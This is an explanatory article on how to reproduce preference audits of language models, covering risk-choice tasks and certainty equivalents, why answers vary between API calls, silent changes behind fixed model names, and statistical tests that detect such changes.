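# Reproducing Preference Audits of Language Models When Their APIs Vary and Models Are Retired

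## What is a preference audit, and what would it mean to reproduce one?

A preference audit is a study that gives a language model economic choice tasks, such as a sure payment against a gamble, and infers preferences from its choices. A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and "choice" here means only the option letter it outputs. Researchers run these audits because people have begun to delegate financial decisions to models. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, cite negotiation, lending and advice on household saving. Someone who delegates such a decision cannot specify in advance how much risk to take in every case, so the model's default attitude to risk applies in the cases they leave out.

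Most audits study commercial models that researchers access through an API and cannot keep a copy of. The same question can get different answers on different calls, the company may change how it runs the model, and it withdraws the model within a few years. What it means to reproduce such an audit depends on what the audit measured.

### A gamble and eleven sure amounts

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, starts with a task in which a model chooses between a gamble and a certain payoff. The gamble pays 20 tokens (play money, not tokens of text) with probability one half and nothing otherwise, so its expected value, the average payoff over many plays, is 10. The researchers vary the certain payoff from 5 to 15 tokens in steps of one and put each of the eleven versions to the model 50 times,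 which makes 550 answers for one wording of the question. In the prompt, they describe a choice game, label the options A and B, tell the model to assess which is better for it, and ask for the letter in a fixed format.

For each sure amount the data boil down to one share: in how many of the 50 answers did the model take the sure thing? At 5 tokens one expects mostly gambles, at 15 hardly any. Somewhere in between the share passes one half, and the amount at which it does so is the certainty equivalent, the sure amount at which the chooser is indifferent between that amount and the gamble. To locate it, Mikaelson and colleagues rescale the sure amounts to a variable u that runs from 0 to 1 and fit an S-shaped logistic curve to the shares:

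Pr(sure | u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁u)))

The curve equals one half when β₀ + β₁u = 0, so u = −β₀/β₁. Converting this value of u back into tokens gives the certainty equivalent.

Suppose a chooser is offered either a sure number of tokens or a gamble worth 10 tokens on average. It always gambles when the sure amount is 7 or less and always takes the sure amount when it is 11 or more. In between, it takes the sure amount 10 times out of 50 at 8 tokens, 25 times at 9 and 40 times at 10. Its curve crosses one half at about 9, so its certainty equivalent is about 9 tokens. Economists call this chooser risk averse because it gives up about one token of expected value to avoid the risk, and they call that token its risk premium. A chooser with a certainty equivalent above 10 would be risk seeking.

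A risk-neutral chooser looks only at expected value, but its fitted crossing point is usually not exactly 10, the sure amount at which the options tie. It gambles against every amount up to 9 and takes the sure amount from 11 on, so the fit depends on what it does at 10. If it takes the sure amount there, the share of sure choices jumps from zero at 9 to 100% at 10. Since no sure amount lies between them, any steep curve that crosses in that gap fits about equally well. The fitting procedure, which includes a small penalty on extreme coefficients, puts the crossing near the middle, at 9.5. If the chooser gambles on ties, the crossing is near 10.5. The crossing is at 10 only if the chooser splits its answers evenly at the tie.

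The published figures fit this reading. When models chose for themselves, four of the nine (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3-8B) had a certainty equivalent of 9.50, with a 95% interval from 9.02 to 9.98. That interval spans almost exactly the gap between two neighbouring sure amounts, and it is wide because the switch is so sharp. GLM-5.2 also had a certainty equivalent of 9.50, but with a narrower interval of 9.35 to 9.65, presumably because its mixed answers near the switching point allowed a more precise estimate of the curve.

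Mikaelson and colleagues leave the tie rule implicit. Their appendix reports that GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash switch at the first sure amount below expected value on every ladder of amounts, as would a chooser who takes the sure amount on a tie. In the token task, they count the resulting score of 9.49 as perfect risk neutrality. But in a set of purely numerical gambles, they place neutrality exactly at the expected value and describe models with the same switching pattern as mildly risk averse. The two definitions of neutrality differ by half a step of the ladder. With steps of a tenth of a token, the same chooser would have scored about 9.95, so anyone who repeats the task with a different spacing or tie rule can get a different number from identical preferences.

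### Other instruments

The token task is a variant of the multiple price list, in which a chooser works through a column of paired options and the researcher notes where the choice switches. Some experimenters show the whole column at once, but Mikaelson and colleagues present each pair separately so that the chooser can't take hints from the range of amounts.

In budget tasks, the chooser divides a sum between goods as their prices change, and the researcher checks whether a single set of preferences could have produced all the divisions. Buchanan and Foster apply a related set of six consistency tests to menus of investments. The models they tested ranked the investments consistently, but moving an option within the menu could change how strongly a model favoured it. In a dictator game, one player decides how to divide money with another, who has no say. An ultimatum game lets the second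 player refuse the division, in which case both get nothing. Tasks about time offer a choice between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later.

Psychologists have added pairs of questions that differ only in framing. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reuses a pair from Kahneman and Tversky. Someone who has just received $1,000 chooses between an even chance of $1,000 more and a certain $500 more. Someone who has just received $2,000 chooses between an even chance of losing $1,000 and a certain loss of $500. The possible final sums are the same, yet most people take the certain option in the first question and gamble in the second. A model that does the same gives human-like answers and violates expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk.

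### Stand-ins for people, and models as subjects

Much of the practice goes back to a paper that John Horton first circulated in 2023. The current version, *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2026), argues that a model trained on human writing is an implicit computational model of people. It calls such a model *Homo silicus*, after the *Homo economicus* of theory, and proposes that economists use it in the same way, by giving it tastes and information, placing it in a scenario, and observing what it does. In a set of dictator games, models instructed to care only about equality, only about efficiency, or only about themselves chose accordingly. Without such instructions, some models chose the efficient division and others tended to be selfish. That last result comes close to a small audit, although the paper states explicitly that its aim is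 to learn about humans and that studying the behaviour of models is a separate line of research.

The separate line of research began at about the same time. As Bini and colleagues recount, Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 Turbo was more economically rational than human subjects in several kinds of individual decision, and that its choices varied less. A year later, Mei and colleagues reported that GPT-4 showed human-like traits when it played games.

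Losing a model affects the two uses differently. Horton's first draft relied on versions of GPT-3 that are now deprecated. Horton and colleagues moved those results to an appendix, reran the experiments on dozens of newer models, and expect the new results to become dated too. This is acceptable for their purpose because they are studying people, who are still available for comparison. In an audit, the model itself is the object of study, so replacing it with another model changes the question.

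The two are harder to separate in practice than in theory. Mikaelson and colleagues distinguish risk attitudes a model might have of its own from those it adopts because it expects its users to hold them. The results depend considerably on whom the prompt tells the model to choose for. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, had a certainty equivalent of 9.60 when choosing for itself and 7.76 when choosing for a human; for Claude Opus 5 the figures were 9.10 and 7.98. A repetition that changed the beneficiary would measure something different.

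### What an API call contains

Researchers question a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send a structured request and receive a structured reply. A request in Open Responses' *Reference Endpoints* (2026) contains an authorization token, a model name and the input text. In OpenAI's *Create a model response*, each message also has a role, and instructions in the "system" or "developer" role take precedence over those in the "user" role. If the request names an existing conversation, its earlier messages are placed before the new input. A gamble that follows ten others is therefore a different stimulus from the same gamble on its own, even if the researcher typed identical words. The reply contains text or a refusal and, on request, logprobs, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens. OpenAI's example reply also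 includes an identifier, a creation time and a temperature of 1.0.

Temperature controls how randomly the model draws the next token. The model gives each possible token i a score sᵢ, and at temperature τ the probability of token i is exp(sᵢ/τ) divided by the sum of exp(sⱼ/τ) over all tokens j. If A scores one point above B and every other token has negligible probability, the model chooses A 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% of the time at 0.5, and always at zero, where it picks the most probable token. When the answer is a single letter, changing the temperature makes the curve of choice shares steeper or flatter but does not change the certainty equivalent, because equal scores give even odds at any temperature above zero. If the model writes out some reasoning first, the certainty equivalent may change, because chance then also affects the reasoning that leads to the letter.

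Buchanan and Foster read the scores directly from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. For closed models, they had to estimate them from repeated choices, as one would with human subjects.

The model name in the request can be a snapshot name or an alias. A snapshot is a particular version with a fixed name that usually includes a date, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. An alias is an undated name that the provider may point at a newer snapshot. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user noted that gpt-4o then pointed to the August 2024 snapshot and asked when that had started. OpenAI's *Changelog* records an update to another alias, chat-latest. However, not every undated name is an alias. According to Anthropic's *Models overview*, undated names from the Claude 4.6 generation onwards are fixed versions, whereas the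 older short name claude-sonnet-4-5 is a pointer.

An endpoint is one model as served by one provider at one address. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is available from Anthropic, on Amazon Bedrock and on Google Cloud, and Anthropic lists a differently formatted name for each, so a single snapshot has at least three endpoints. Every endpoint has a serving stack, which is everything between the request and the answer except the weights (the model's learned parameters): the hardware, the numerical code, the grouping of requests into batches, and any hidden prompts and filters. The snapshot name in a published paper does not specify most of this.

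### Reanalysis, rerun and successor study

A reanalysis recomputes a study's results from its archived responses, without access to the model, to test whether the published numbers follow from those responses. For the token task, anyone with the archive could settle the question of ties in minutes by looking up how often each model took the sure amount at exactly 10. A reanalysis can also clear up mistakes. Mikaelson and colleagues write that Claude Opus 5 is substantially more stable than its rivals, but they measure stability by the spread of the certainty equivalent, and Opus 5 is the least stable of the four models in their table, with a spread of 0.312 tokens against less than 0.04 for the others.

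In a rerun, a researcher sends the same prompts to the same named snapshot again. This tests whether the model, as its provider serves it, behaves in the reported way on more than one occasion.

A successor study applies the same protocol to a newer model to test whether a finding extends beyond the original model. Horton and colleagues offer software that makes it easy to repeat their experiments on almost any model, and each run on a newer model is a successor study. A different result does not refute the original audit, because that audit made a claim about another model. Such differences are fairly common. Mikaelson and colleagues, for instance, find recent models closer to risk neutrality than older ones.

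The obstacles do not affect these exercises equally.

| Obstacle | Reanalysis | Rerun | Successor study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation between calls | No effect, since the answers are on file | Blurs the comparison, so small differences need many calls | Blurs the old result and the new one |
| Undisclosed change | Does not block it, but one archive may mix answers from before and after the change | Undermines it, because an altered system may answer under the old name | Weakens the baseline, because nobody knows exactly which system the old numbers describe |
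| Retirement | No effect | Blocks it, unless the weights are public | Leaves it possible, but only against the old archive |

A rerun that disagrees with the original is hard to interpret because the answers may have differed by chance or the provider may have changed something, and either could produce the same change in the certainty equivalent. Making more calls reduces the effect of chance but doesn't guard against changes by the provider. In *Feature Request*, another thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked for a dated snapshot of the GPT-5 chat model so that its behaviour would not change after results were published. A dated name would rule out a silent switch to a newer version, but changes in the serving stack could still affect the answers.

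An audit can be rerun on the same model only until that model is retired, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists shutdown dates. Much of that time can pass before researchers release their results. Bini and colleagues chose from the models that existed when they began their study in 2023, and their working paper is dated January 2026.

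## Why does the same model answer the same question differently from one call to the next?

A model's answers vary mostly because the software that runs it draws each token at random, with odds that depend on the model's scores. Setting the temperature to zero stops this random sampling, but answers still differ now and then because the scores vary slightly from one call to the next.

An audit needs to distinguish variation due to random draws from variation due to small changes in the scores. The draws carry information about preference, because an option with a much higher score is chosen nearly every time, while one with a slightly higher score is chosen barely more than half the time. The small changes in the scores depend on things like how busy the server is, so they carry no information about preference.

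### Drawing a token

The software first uses the softmax function to turn the scores into probabilities at the chosen temperature τ. It then divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, giving each token a segment as long as its probability. It generates a number in that interval and picks the token whose segment contains it. As Hydari and Iqbal explain in *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a deterministic algorithm computes this number from a starting value called the seed. With the same seed and exactly the same probabilities, the software picks the same token.

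In a gamble task where only the letters A and B have any appreciable probability, the formula depends only on the gap between their scores, d = s_A − s_B:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/τ))

Economists have long used the same formula, called the logit, to describe human choices. Mikaelson and colleagues fit this S-shaped curve to their choice shares. If a model answers with only a letter at temperature 1, their fitted β₀ + β₁u estimates the score gap in favour of the sure payment, assuming the gap changes linearly with the amount.

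At temperature zero, the model always takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding. Hydari and Iqbal point out that as the temperature falls towards zero, the formula splits the probability evenly between tokens tied for the highest score, but greedy decoding typically takes whichever comes first in the model's vocabulary. A model with exactly equal scores for A and B would then give the same letter every time because of vocabulary order, not preference.

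### Why the scores change

Computers round most numbers to a fixed number of significant digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 4 and 4 to 1,230. If it starts from 1,230, adding the first 4 gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and adding the second does the same. If it adds the fours first, it gets 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a program that summed the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

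Language models add up thousands of terms at every step, often in BF16, a format that uses 16 bits per number and keeps only two to three significant digits. Yuan, Li and colleagues show in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (2025) that BF16 rounds 1.00012 to 1.

Rounding explains why the order of addition matters, but not why the order changes. Many accounts blame parallel hardware, including one by Yuan and colleagues that Thinking Machines Lab quotes as incomplete. Models run on graphics processors (GPUs), whose many cores work at once. If the cores added their results to a total as they finished, the order would depend on which core finished first. But the routines that produce text from a language model generally don't add numbers this way. The lab multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got results that were identical to the last bit. A server that processed exactly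 the same set of requests again would produce exactly the same scores.

But a server rarely gets the same set of requests twice. To save time, it processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its numerical routines, called kernels, divide the work according to the batch's size. When there are many requests, each core can compute a whole sum. When there are few, some cores would be idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and combines the partial sums. This groups the same terms differently, which changes the rounding. In another of the lab's tests, multiplying one row of numbers by a matrix gave different results when the row was alone and when it was in a batch of 2,048 rows. Each result was the same whenever the lab repeated that case.

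A kernel is batch-invariant if the result for one request does not depend on what else is in the batch. Ordinary kernels are not batch-invariant, so the same request can give different results as the batch size changes with other users' traffic. Hydari and Iqbal note that the batch size can even change in the middle of an answer, because servers add and remove requests while they generate text. The kernel regroups sums to keep the cores of parallel hardware busy, but the hardware adds no randomness of its own, and servers without GPUs have the same problem.

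Thinking Machines Lab says that nearly all endpoints give unrepeatable answers primarily because their load varies. It tested this on open-weight models that it ran itself, so its claim about commercial endpoints is an inference from how serving software usually works. Providers may also run one model on several generations of hardware or versions of a library, and either could change the scores even with identical batches.

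### How much do answers vary at temperature zero?

The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, 1,000 times at temperature zero and let each answer run to 1,000 tokens. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the lab switched to batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

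That is good evidence about the cause, though it comes from a single prompt. It also suggests that one-letter answers vary far less than essays, because the first 100 tokens were identical in every answer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), a post about the open-source serving program SGLang, reports a test that repeated several prompts 50 times under changing batch conditions. Ordinary kernels produced up to 18 different outputs for a prompt, while batch-invariant kernels produced the same output every time.

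Yuan and colleagues asked whether such differences change test results. They ran four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters at temperature zero in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. One of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, writes out long reasoning. Its accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation across the configurations of 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32, which uses 32 bits per number. For the two models that do not reason at length, the standard deviation in BF16 was below 2 points.

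The 9-point figure calls for caution because each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points. The texts varied much more than the scores. In BF16, responses to over 90% of the MATH500 problems diverged at some point, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Most of those divergences evidently left the final answer unchanged or cancelled out in the score.

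Yuan and colleagues also tested models at temperature 0.7 and concluded that numerical precision adds further variance to sampled results, but their figures only weakly support this. With 16 runs of each AIME problem, the reasoning model's average accuracy had a standard deviation across configurations of 1.7 points in BF16. But each average covered only 480 answers (16 runs of 30 problems), so random sampling alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 2.3 points. With 64 runs, the BF16 standard deviation fell to 0.37 points, below the 0.74 for FP32. Numerical noise seems to add little variance to a study that already averages over many draws.

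In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much token probabilities vary between runs, using four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on four types of processor. They put each test prompt into batches of 2 to 16 with randomly chosen other prompts and recorded the ten most probable tokens at every step over 50 runs. About 90% of the recorded probabilities changed by less than 0.01%, and only about 1% changed by as much as 5%. The large changes occurred in tokens with probabilities between roughly 0.1 and 0.9, although the underlying scores were about equally noisy across the whole probability range.

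Because P(A) follows a logistic curve, a small change ε in the score gap changes P(A) by about P(A) × (1 − P(A)) × ε/τ, where τ is the temperature. At temperature 1, a change of 0.05 in the gap moves a probability of 50% by 1.25 percentage points and a probability of 99% by only 0.05 points.

Fu and colleagues saw more variation with larger batches, but Yuan and colleagues saw more with smaller ones. Their set-ups differed, with the first study using one GPU at a time and the second using two or four. An auditor working through an API can't choose the batch size.

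### The trouble with indifference

Suppose a model scores A higher than the alternative by d = 0.02, and serving noise shifts this gap by up to 0.05 in either direction. The gap then lies between −0.03 and 0.07. A second question has a gap of 2 and the same noise. The probability of answering A is as follows.

| Score gap | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02, give or take 0.05 | 49.3% to 51.7% | 43% to 67% | 0% or 100%, depending on the noise |
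| 2, give or take 0.05 | 87.5% to 88.6% | Above 99.9% | 100% |

At temperature 1 the noise hardly matters for either question. At temperature zero it decides the answer to the first question outright and has no effect on the second. Lowering the temperature to get steadier answers therefore works for questions on which the model has a clear preference and makes matters worse where it is nearly indifferent. (Researchers have turned this sensitivity to use, with near-tied prompts that help them detect changes to a model.)

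A noise level of 0.05 is not extreme. Yuan and colleagues report the probabilities at a point where two runs of the same model diverged. In one run "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%, and in the other "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%. The gap between the two words' scores therefore changed by about 0.125. Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart, so if the scores were in that range, rounding one of them to the next number up or down would have been enough to cause the change.

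Price lists create this situation by design, because the certainty equivalent is the sure amount at which the score gap is zero. The chooser with a certainty equivalent of about 9 took the sure payment 10 times out of 50 at 8 tokens, 25 times at 9 and 40 times at 10. If those answers were draws at temperature 1, the score gaps in favour of the sure payment are about −1.39, 0 and 1.39. Noise of 0.05 in the gaps cannot change the greedy answer at 8 or 10, but it can decide the answer at 9. If the chooser takes the sure payment at 9, the switch lies between 8 and 9 and the estimated certainty equivalent is 8.5; if it gambles, the estimate is 9.5. Noise too small to notice in the choice shares can therefore move the estimate by a full token, which could make a moderately risk-averse chooser look nearly risk-neutral.

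With sampled answers, the same noise moves the crossing point by only 0.05/1.39, or about 0.04 tokens. Sampling adds its own error, roughly a tenth of a token with 50 answers per amount, but an auditor can calculate that error and reduce it by making more calls. Repeating the greedy question 50 times doesn't help in the same way, because the repetitions reflect how the server's load varied during the session. If the load was steady, all 50 answers may agree, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

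Many current models switch too sharply for this to matter. If a model always chooses the gamble over 9 tokens and always takes 10 tokens over the gamble, one answer is probably much more likely than the other at both amounts, and greedy decoding would find the same switching point. But the auditor has to sample to learn this, because a single greedy answer looks the same whether it was slightly or far more likely than the alternative.

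If the API returns logprobs, one call gives P(A) for a bare-letter answer, with only about a percentage point of numerical noise. Estimating a probability near 50% by counting the letters returned takes 1,600 calls to reach a standard error of 1.25 points.

### When the model reasons before it answers

The shortcut fails if the model writes out its reasoning first. The model computes the scores for each new token from all the text so far, including the tokens it has already written. If the top two candidates for an early token have nearly equal scores and their order flips between calls, the model computes all later scores from different text.

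The chance of such a flip grows with the length of the output. If one token in 1,000 were close enough to a tie for a change in server load to flip it, a one-token answer would have a 0.1% chance of changing, while a text with 1,000 tokens of reasoning would have a 63% chance of diverging somewhere. Yuan and colleagues found that reasoning models often have very small gaps between their top two tokens, which makes flips more likely. On the AIME problems, the length of the reasoning model's answers had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens across configurations, compared with 211 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which answers more directly.

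A model can word its answer differently from one call to the next and still make the same choice. If it computes the expected value of a 50% chance of winning 20 tokens, it should get 10 however it phrases the calculation. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which the final answers were often much more stable than the text around them. The choice is more likely to change when the reasoning depends on what the model happens to weigh first, such as the expected value or the appeal of a guaranteed payment.

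Once the model has written that the gamble is worth more, its answer letter is almost determined. The letter's logprob measures how likely the letter is after that reasoning, not how often the model would reason that way. Greedy decoding can even return the minority answer. For example, a model might open with a comparison of expected values 40% of the time and then always gamble. It might open with the danger of getting nothing 30% of the time and the comfort of certainty the other 30%, and always take the sure payment after either opening. Sampling would show the sure payment 60% of the time, but greedy decoding would follow the most common opening and return the gamble.

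### What it costs to make answers repeatable

Batch-invariant kernels always group the terms of a sum in the same way. One might always split a sum over 1,000 elements into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, whereas an ordinary kernel would choose the number of pieces according to how many cores were free. This makes them slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's test with the small model Qwen3-8B, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with a first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS reported an average slowdown of about 34% in September 2025. At that time, its deterministic mode was reliable on at most two GPUs and did not support mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network.

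For someone auditing an open-weight model, a third more computing time on a few hundred short questions is negligible. A commercial provider would need that extra time on every customer request, which presumably explains why few offer the guarantee. Even with the same kernels, scores may differ on another type of GPU or with another version of the underlying library.

Higher precision makes the rounding errors so small that they rarely flip a token, even though the order of the sums can still vary. It therefore also helps when the hardware changes, as the 12 configurations showed. Yuan and colleagues report that FP32 takes twice the memory and twice the time of BF16. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the model in 16 bits and converts each part to 32 bits just before using it. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged. A few near-ties will still flip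 under either method.

Decode-and-verify schemes are meant to combine normal speed with a fixed order of summation. The server generates text with its ordinary fast kernels, recomputes a stretch of it in a fixed order, and starts again from the first token that differs. This resembles speculative decoding, a common technique for speeding up generation in which, as Hydari and Iqbal explain, a small model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them. Checking and redoing text require extra computation, so the scheme should add the least where near-ties are rare.

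All of these require control over the server. Through a commercial API, an auditor can usually set a seed at most, and Hydari and Iqbal note that providers may promise only best-effort determinism even then. Still, at an indifference point, a fixed seed at temperature 1 can be more useful than greedy decoding. If noise moves P(A) between 49.3% and 51.7%, the greedy answer is always at risk of changing because that range includes 50%. If the software draws as described above, the sampled answer changes only when the drawn number falls within that range, which happens for about one seed in 40.

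### Should an audit want deterministic answers?

Joshi and colleagues think much of this effort has the wrong goal. They argue that a language model defines a probability distribution over answers, and that producing one fixed answer per prompt hides that distribution. They report that tests with a single deterministic output overstated how dependable models were when prompts were reworded, and missed rare but dangerous responses. They recommend aiming for "distributional reproducibility" instead of identical output, meaning that repeated runs should yield the same frequencies of answers even if individual answers differ.

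Their objection applies with some force to preference audits. A model that chooses the gamble 51% of the time and one that chooses it 99% of the time give the same answer at temperature zero, even though only the first is nearly indifferent. Audits are partly meant to measure how steeply the choice shares rise with the sure amount, and that information is lost at temperature zero.

Sampling does not require the server's arithmetic to vary. Joshi and colleagues distinguish deliberate sampling from numerical noise, and their evidence concerns what is lost when evaluators stop sampling. LMSYS added a seed for each request to SGLang. The software derives the random part of the draw from this seed, so the same prompt and seed give the same token at any temperature. An auditor can run a question with seeds 1 to 50 and publish the list of answer letters, which are still 50 draws from the model's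 distribution. Someone with the same model, hardware and software can then obtain the same list.

A rerun with the same seeds reproduces the first audit's sampling error exactly. With 50 answers and a true probability near one half, the observed share has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Such a rerun is a good test of whether the software still behaves as it did, but the second auditor needs new seeds to check whether the first audit measured the model's preference correctly.

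## Does a fixed model name guarantee an unchanged model?

A fixed model name does not guarantee an unchanged system. Providers can change how they run a model without renaming it, bugs can alter its answers, and some hosting companies send requests for an old model to a newer one. Researchers have developed cheap ways to look for such changes from outside. They have found dozens of suspected changes at companies that host open-weight models and none at OpenAI, but they have not monitored OpenAI's endpoints long enough to show that changes there are rare.

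### What can change behind a name

A provider can change a model's weights without changing its name. It can train the model further, for instance to stop it answering a newly discovered kind of harmful prompt, or replace it altogether. It can also quantize the weights, which means storing each number with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory and costs less to run. Quantization shifts all the scores a little, so it can change a certainty equivalent even if the provider still considers it the same model.

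A provider can also change the serving stack without changing the weights. It may switch hardware or numerical code, or alter the system prompt, the hidden instructions placed before the user's text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which the version of Grok on X ran with an altered system prompt. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. A filter can also replace an answer with a refusal, and a router can send some requests to servers with different settings.

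A watermark could be especially damaging to a preference audit. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) experiments with a scheme that adds 2.5 to the scores of certain tokens so that the provider can later recognise its own text. If A gets this bonus and B doesn't, a model that is otherwise indifferent between them will answer A 92% of the time. Which tokens get the bonus depends on the preceding text, so the same question would produce the same bias on every call. The paper mentions watermarking as something hosts may do but doesn't name one that does.

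### Aliases move, and some fixed names do too

An alias such as OpenAI's chat-latest is meant to point to different models over time, so an auditor who used it tested whichever model it pointed to that day.

The best-known early evidence of change is a 2023 comparison of openly announced versions of ChatGPT by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou. According to the summary in *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got better at some tasks and worse at others between two releases several months apart. Gao and colleagues cite the comparison to support the claim that endpoints may drift without notice, but it is weak support because, as Chauvin and colleagues point out, the versions were explicitly different. The comparison does show how much can change for someone who keeps using an alias while the provider updates it.

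A company that hosts other developers' open-weight models decides where requests go, so a model name that looks as fixed as a snapshot name can lead to a different model. Together AI, for example, publishes a list of model names whose requests it automatically sends to newer models. Requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 now go to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, which has about twice as many parameters. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) dates the switch to 29 January 2026 and calls the replacement an entirely different model.

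Together AI says that silently redirecting users to a new model "would be misleading". It counts a model as new if, among other things, it has a different architecture, a markedly different style of output, or a price more than 10% higher. In those cases the company gives two weeks' notice, and users have to change the name themselves. It evidently didn't think the 14-billion-parameter replacement met any of these conditions, since its list describes the two models as the same lineage. That may be reasonable for a customer who just wants a working chatbot, but an auditor's script written in December would still run in February and test a different model under the old name.

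The developer martin-helmich noted in an issue for the publishing software Drupal that the web host mittwald was also redirecting the names of two models it had retired in January. Mittwald redirected one of them, a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, to the same 14-billion-parameter Ministral.

### Three bugs behind Claude's model names

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the most detailed account of accidental changes, describes three faults that affected several Claude models in August and September of that year, while customers kept using the same model names.

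The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's system started sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August sent many more Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August.

Suppose a model always takes the sure payment, but 16% of an auditor's calls reach servers where it answers at random. The share of sure choices would fall from 100% to 92%. The effect on a single audit could be larger because Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that after one request had gone to a wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. If this also applied to an auditor's repeated calls, nearly all 50 answers to a question might come from the wrong servers, or none might. The usual standard error, which assumes independent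 answers, would then be far too small.

On 25 August Anthropic introduced a second fault, a wrong setting on its servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The software occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, such as Thai characters in an English answer. An auditor would probably notice this, because the reply would contain no valid option letter.

The third fault would be harder to spot. Anthropic had rewritten the code that selects tokens, and the new version exposed a bug in a fast routine for finding the most probable ones. With certain batch sizes and model configurations, the routine could drop the most probable token. When only A and B are plausible, dropping the more probable letter leaves the other, so the auditor would record that the model chose the gamble even if it strongly prefers the sure payment. Anthropic confirmed the bug for Claude Haiku 3.5 and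 thought it might have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. Greedy decoding doesn't protect against this kind of fault, since Anthropic had already found in December 2024 that its TPU code occasionally dropped the top token at temperature zero.

The effect also depended on where an auditor bought access. On Amazon Bedrock the misrouting never exceeded 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google Cloud it stayed below 0.0004%. The fault that produced stray characters affected neither platform. Two audits of the same snapshot in the same week could therefore have been affected quite differently by these faults.

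Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic found their reports hard to tell from the usual complaints and did not open an investigation until late in the month. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a page on its public status site, marked the incident resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first bug appeared. The company's tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. A model can recover this way in a long answer, but not when it has to reply with a single letter.

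Anthropic says it never lowers a model's quality because of demand or server load. Nothing in the account contradicts this, but an unintended change harms an auditor's data in the same way as a deliberate one.

### Comparing samples of answers

Someone outside the company can only compare an endpoint's current outputs with its earlier ones, or with those of the published weights. The natural way is to repeat a standard test, but this gets expensive. Chauvin and colleagues report that DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day, closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

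Gao and colleagues' method, model equality testing, compares the answers themselves. The auditor collects answers to the same prompts from a reference model and from the endpoint. For any two answers to one prompt, let k be the share of positions at which they have the same token. The distance between the two sources is

D = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

where y and y′ are two answers from the reference, z and z′ are two from the endpoint, and E is the average over all such pairs. If both sources draw from the same distribution, an answer from one resembles an answer from the other as much as two answers from the same source resemble each other, and D is zero.

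For one-letter answers, k is 1 if the letters match and 0 if they don't. If the reference takes the sure payment 50% of the time and the endpoint takes it 80% of the time, two reference answers match with probability 0.5, two endpoint answers with probability 0.68 (0.8² + 0.2²), and one answer from each with probability 0.5. So D = 0.5 + 0.68 − 2(0.5) = 0.18.

With finite samples, D differs somewhat from zero even when the model hasn't changed. To see how large D can get by chance, Gao and colleagues repeatedly draw both samples from the reference model and recompute it. They conclude that the endpoint differs from the reference model if its D is larger than nearly all of these values.

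They tested the method on changes they had made themselves, using 25 Wikipedia passages that the model had to continue for up to 50 tokens. With ten answers per prompt, it detected quantization and watermarking in a median of 77% of trials. It nearly always detected when a different model had been substituted, except between close relatives in the Llama family, where the rate was about 75%. It was weak at distinguishing a model run at 16-bit precision from the same model at 32-bit precision.

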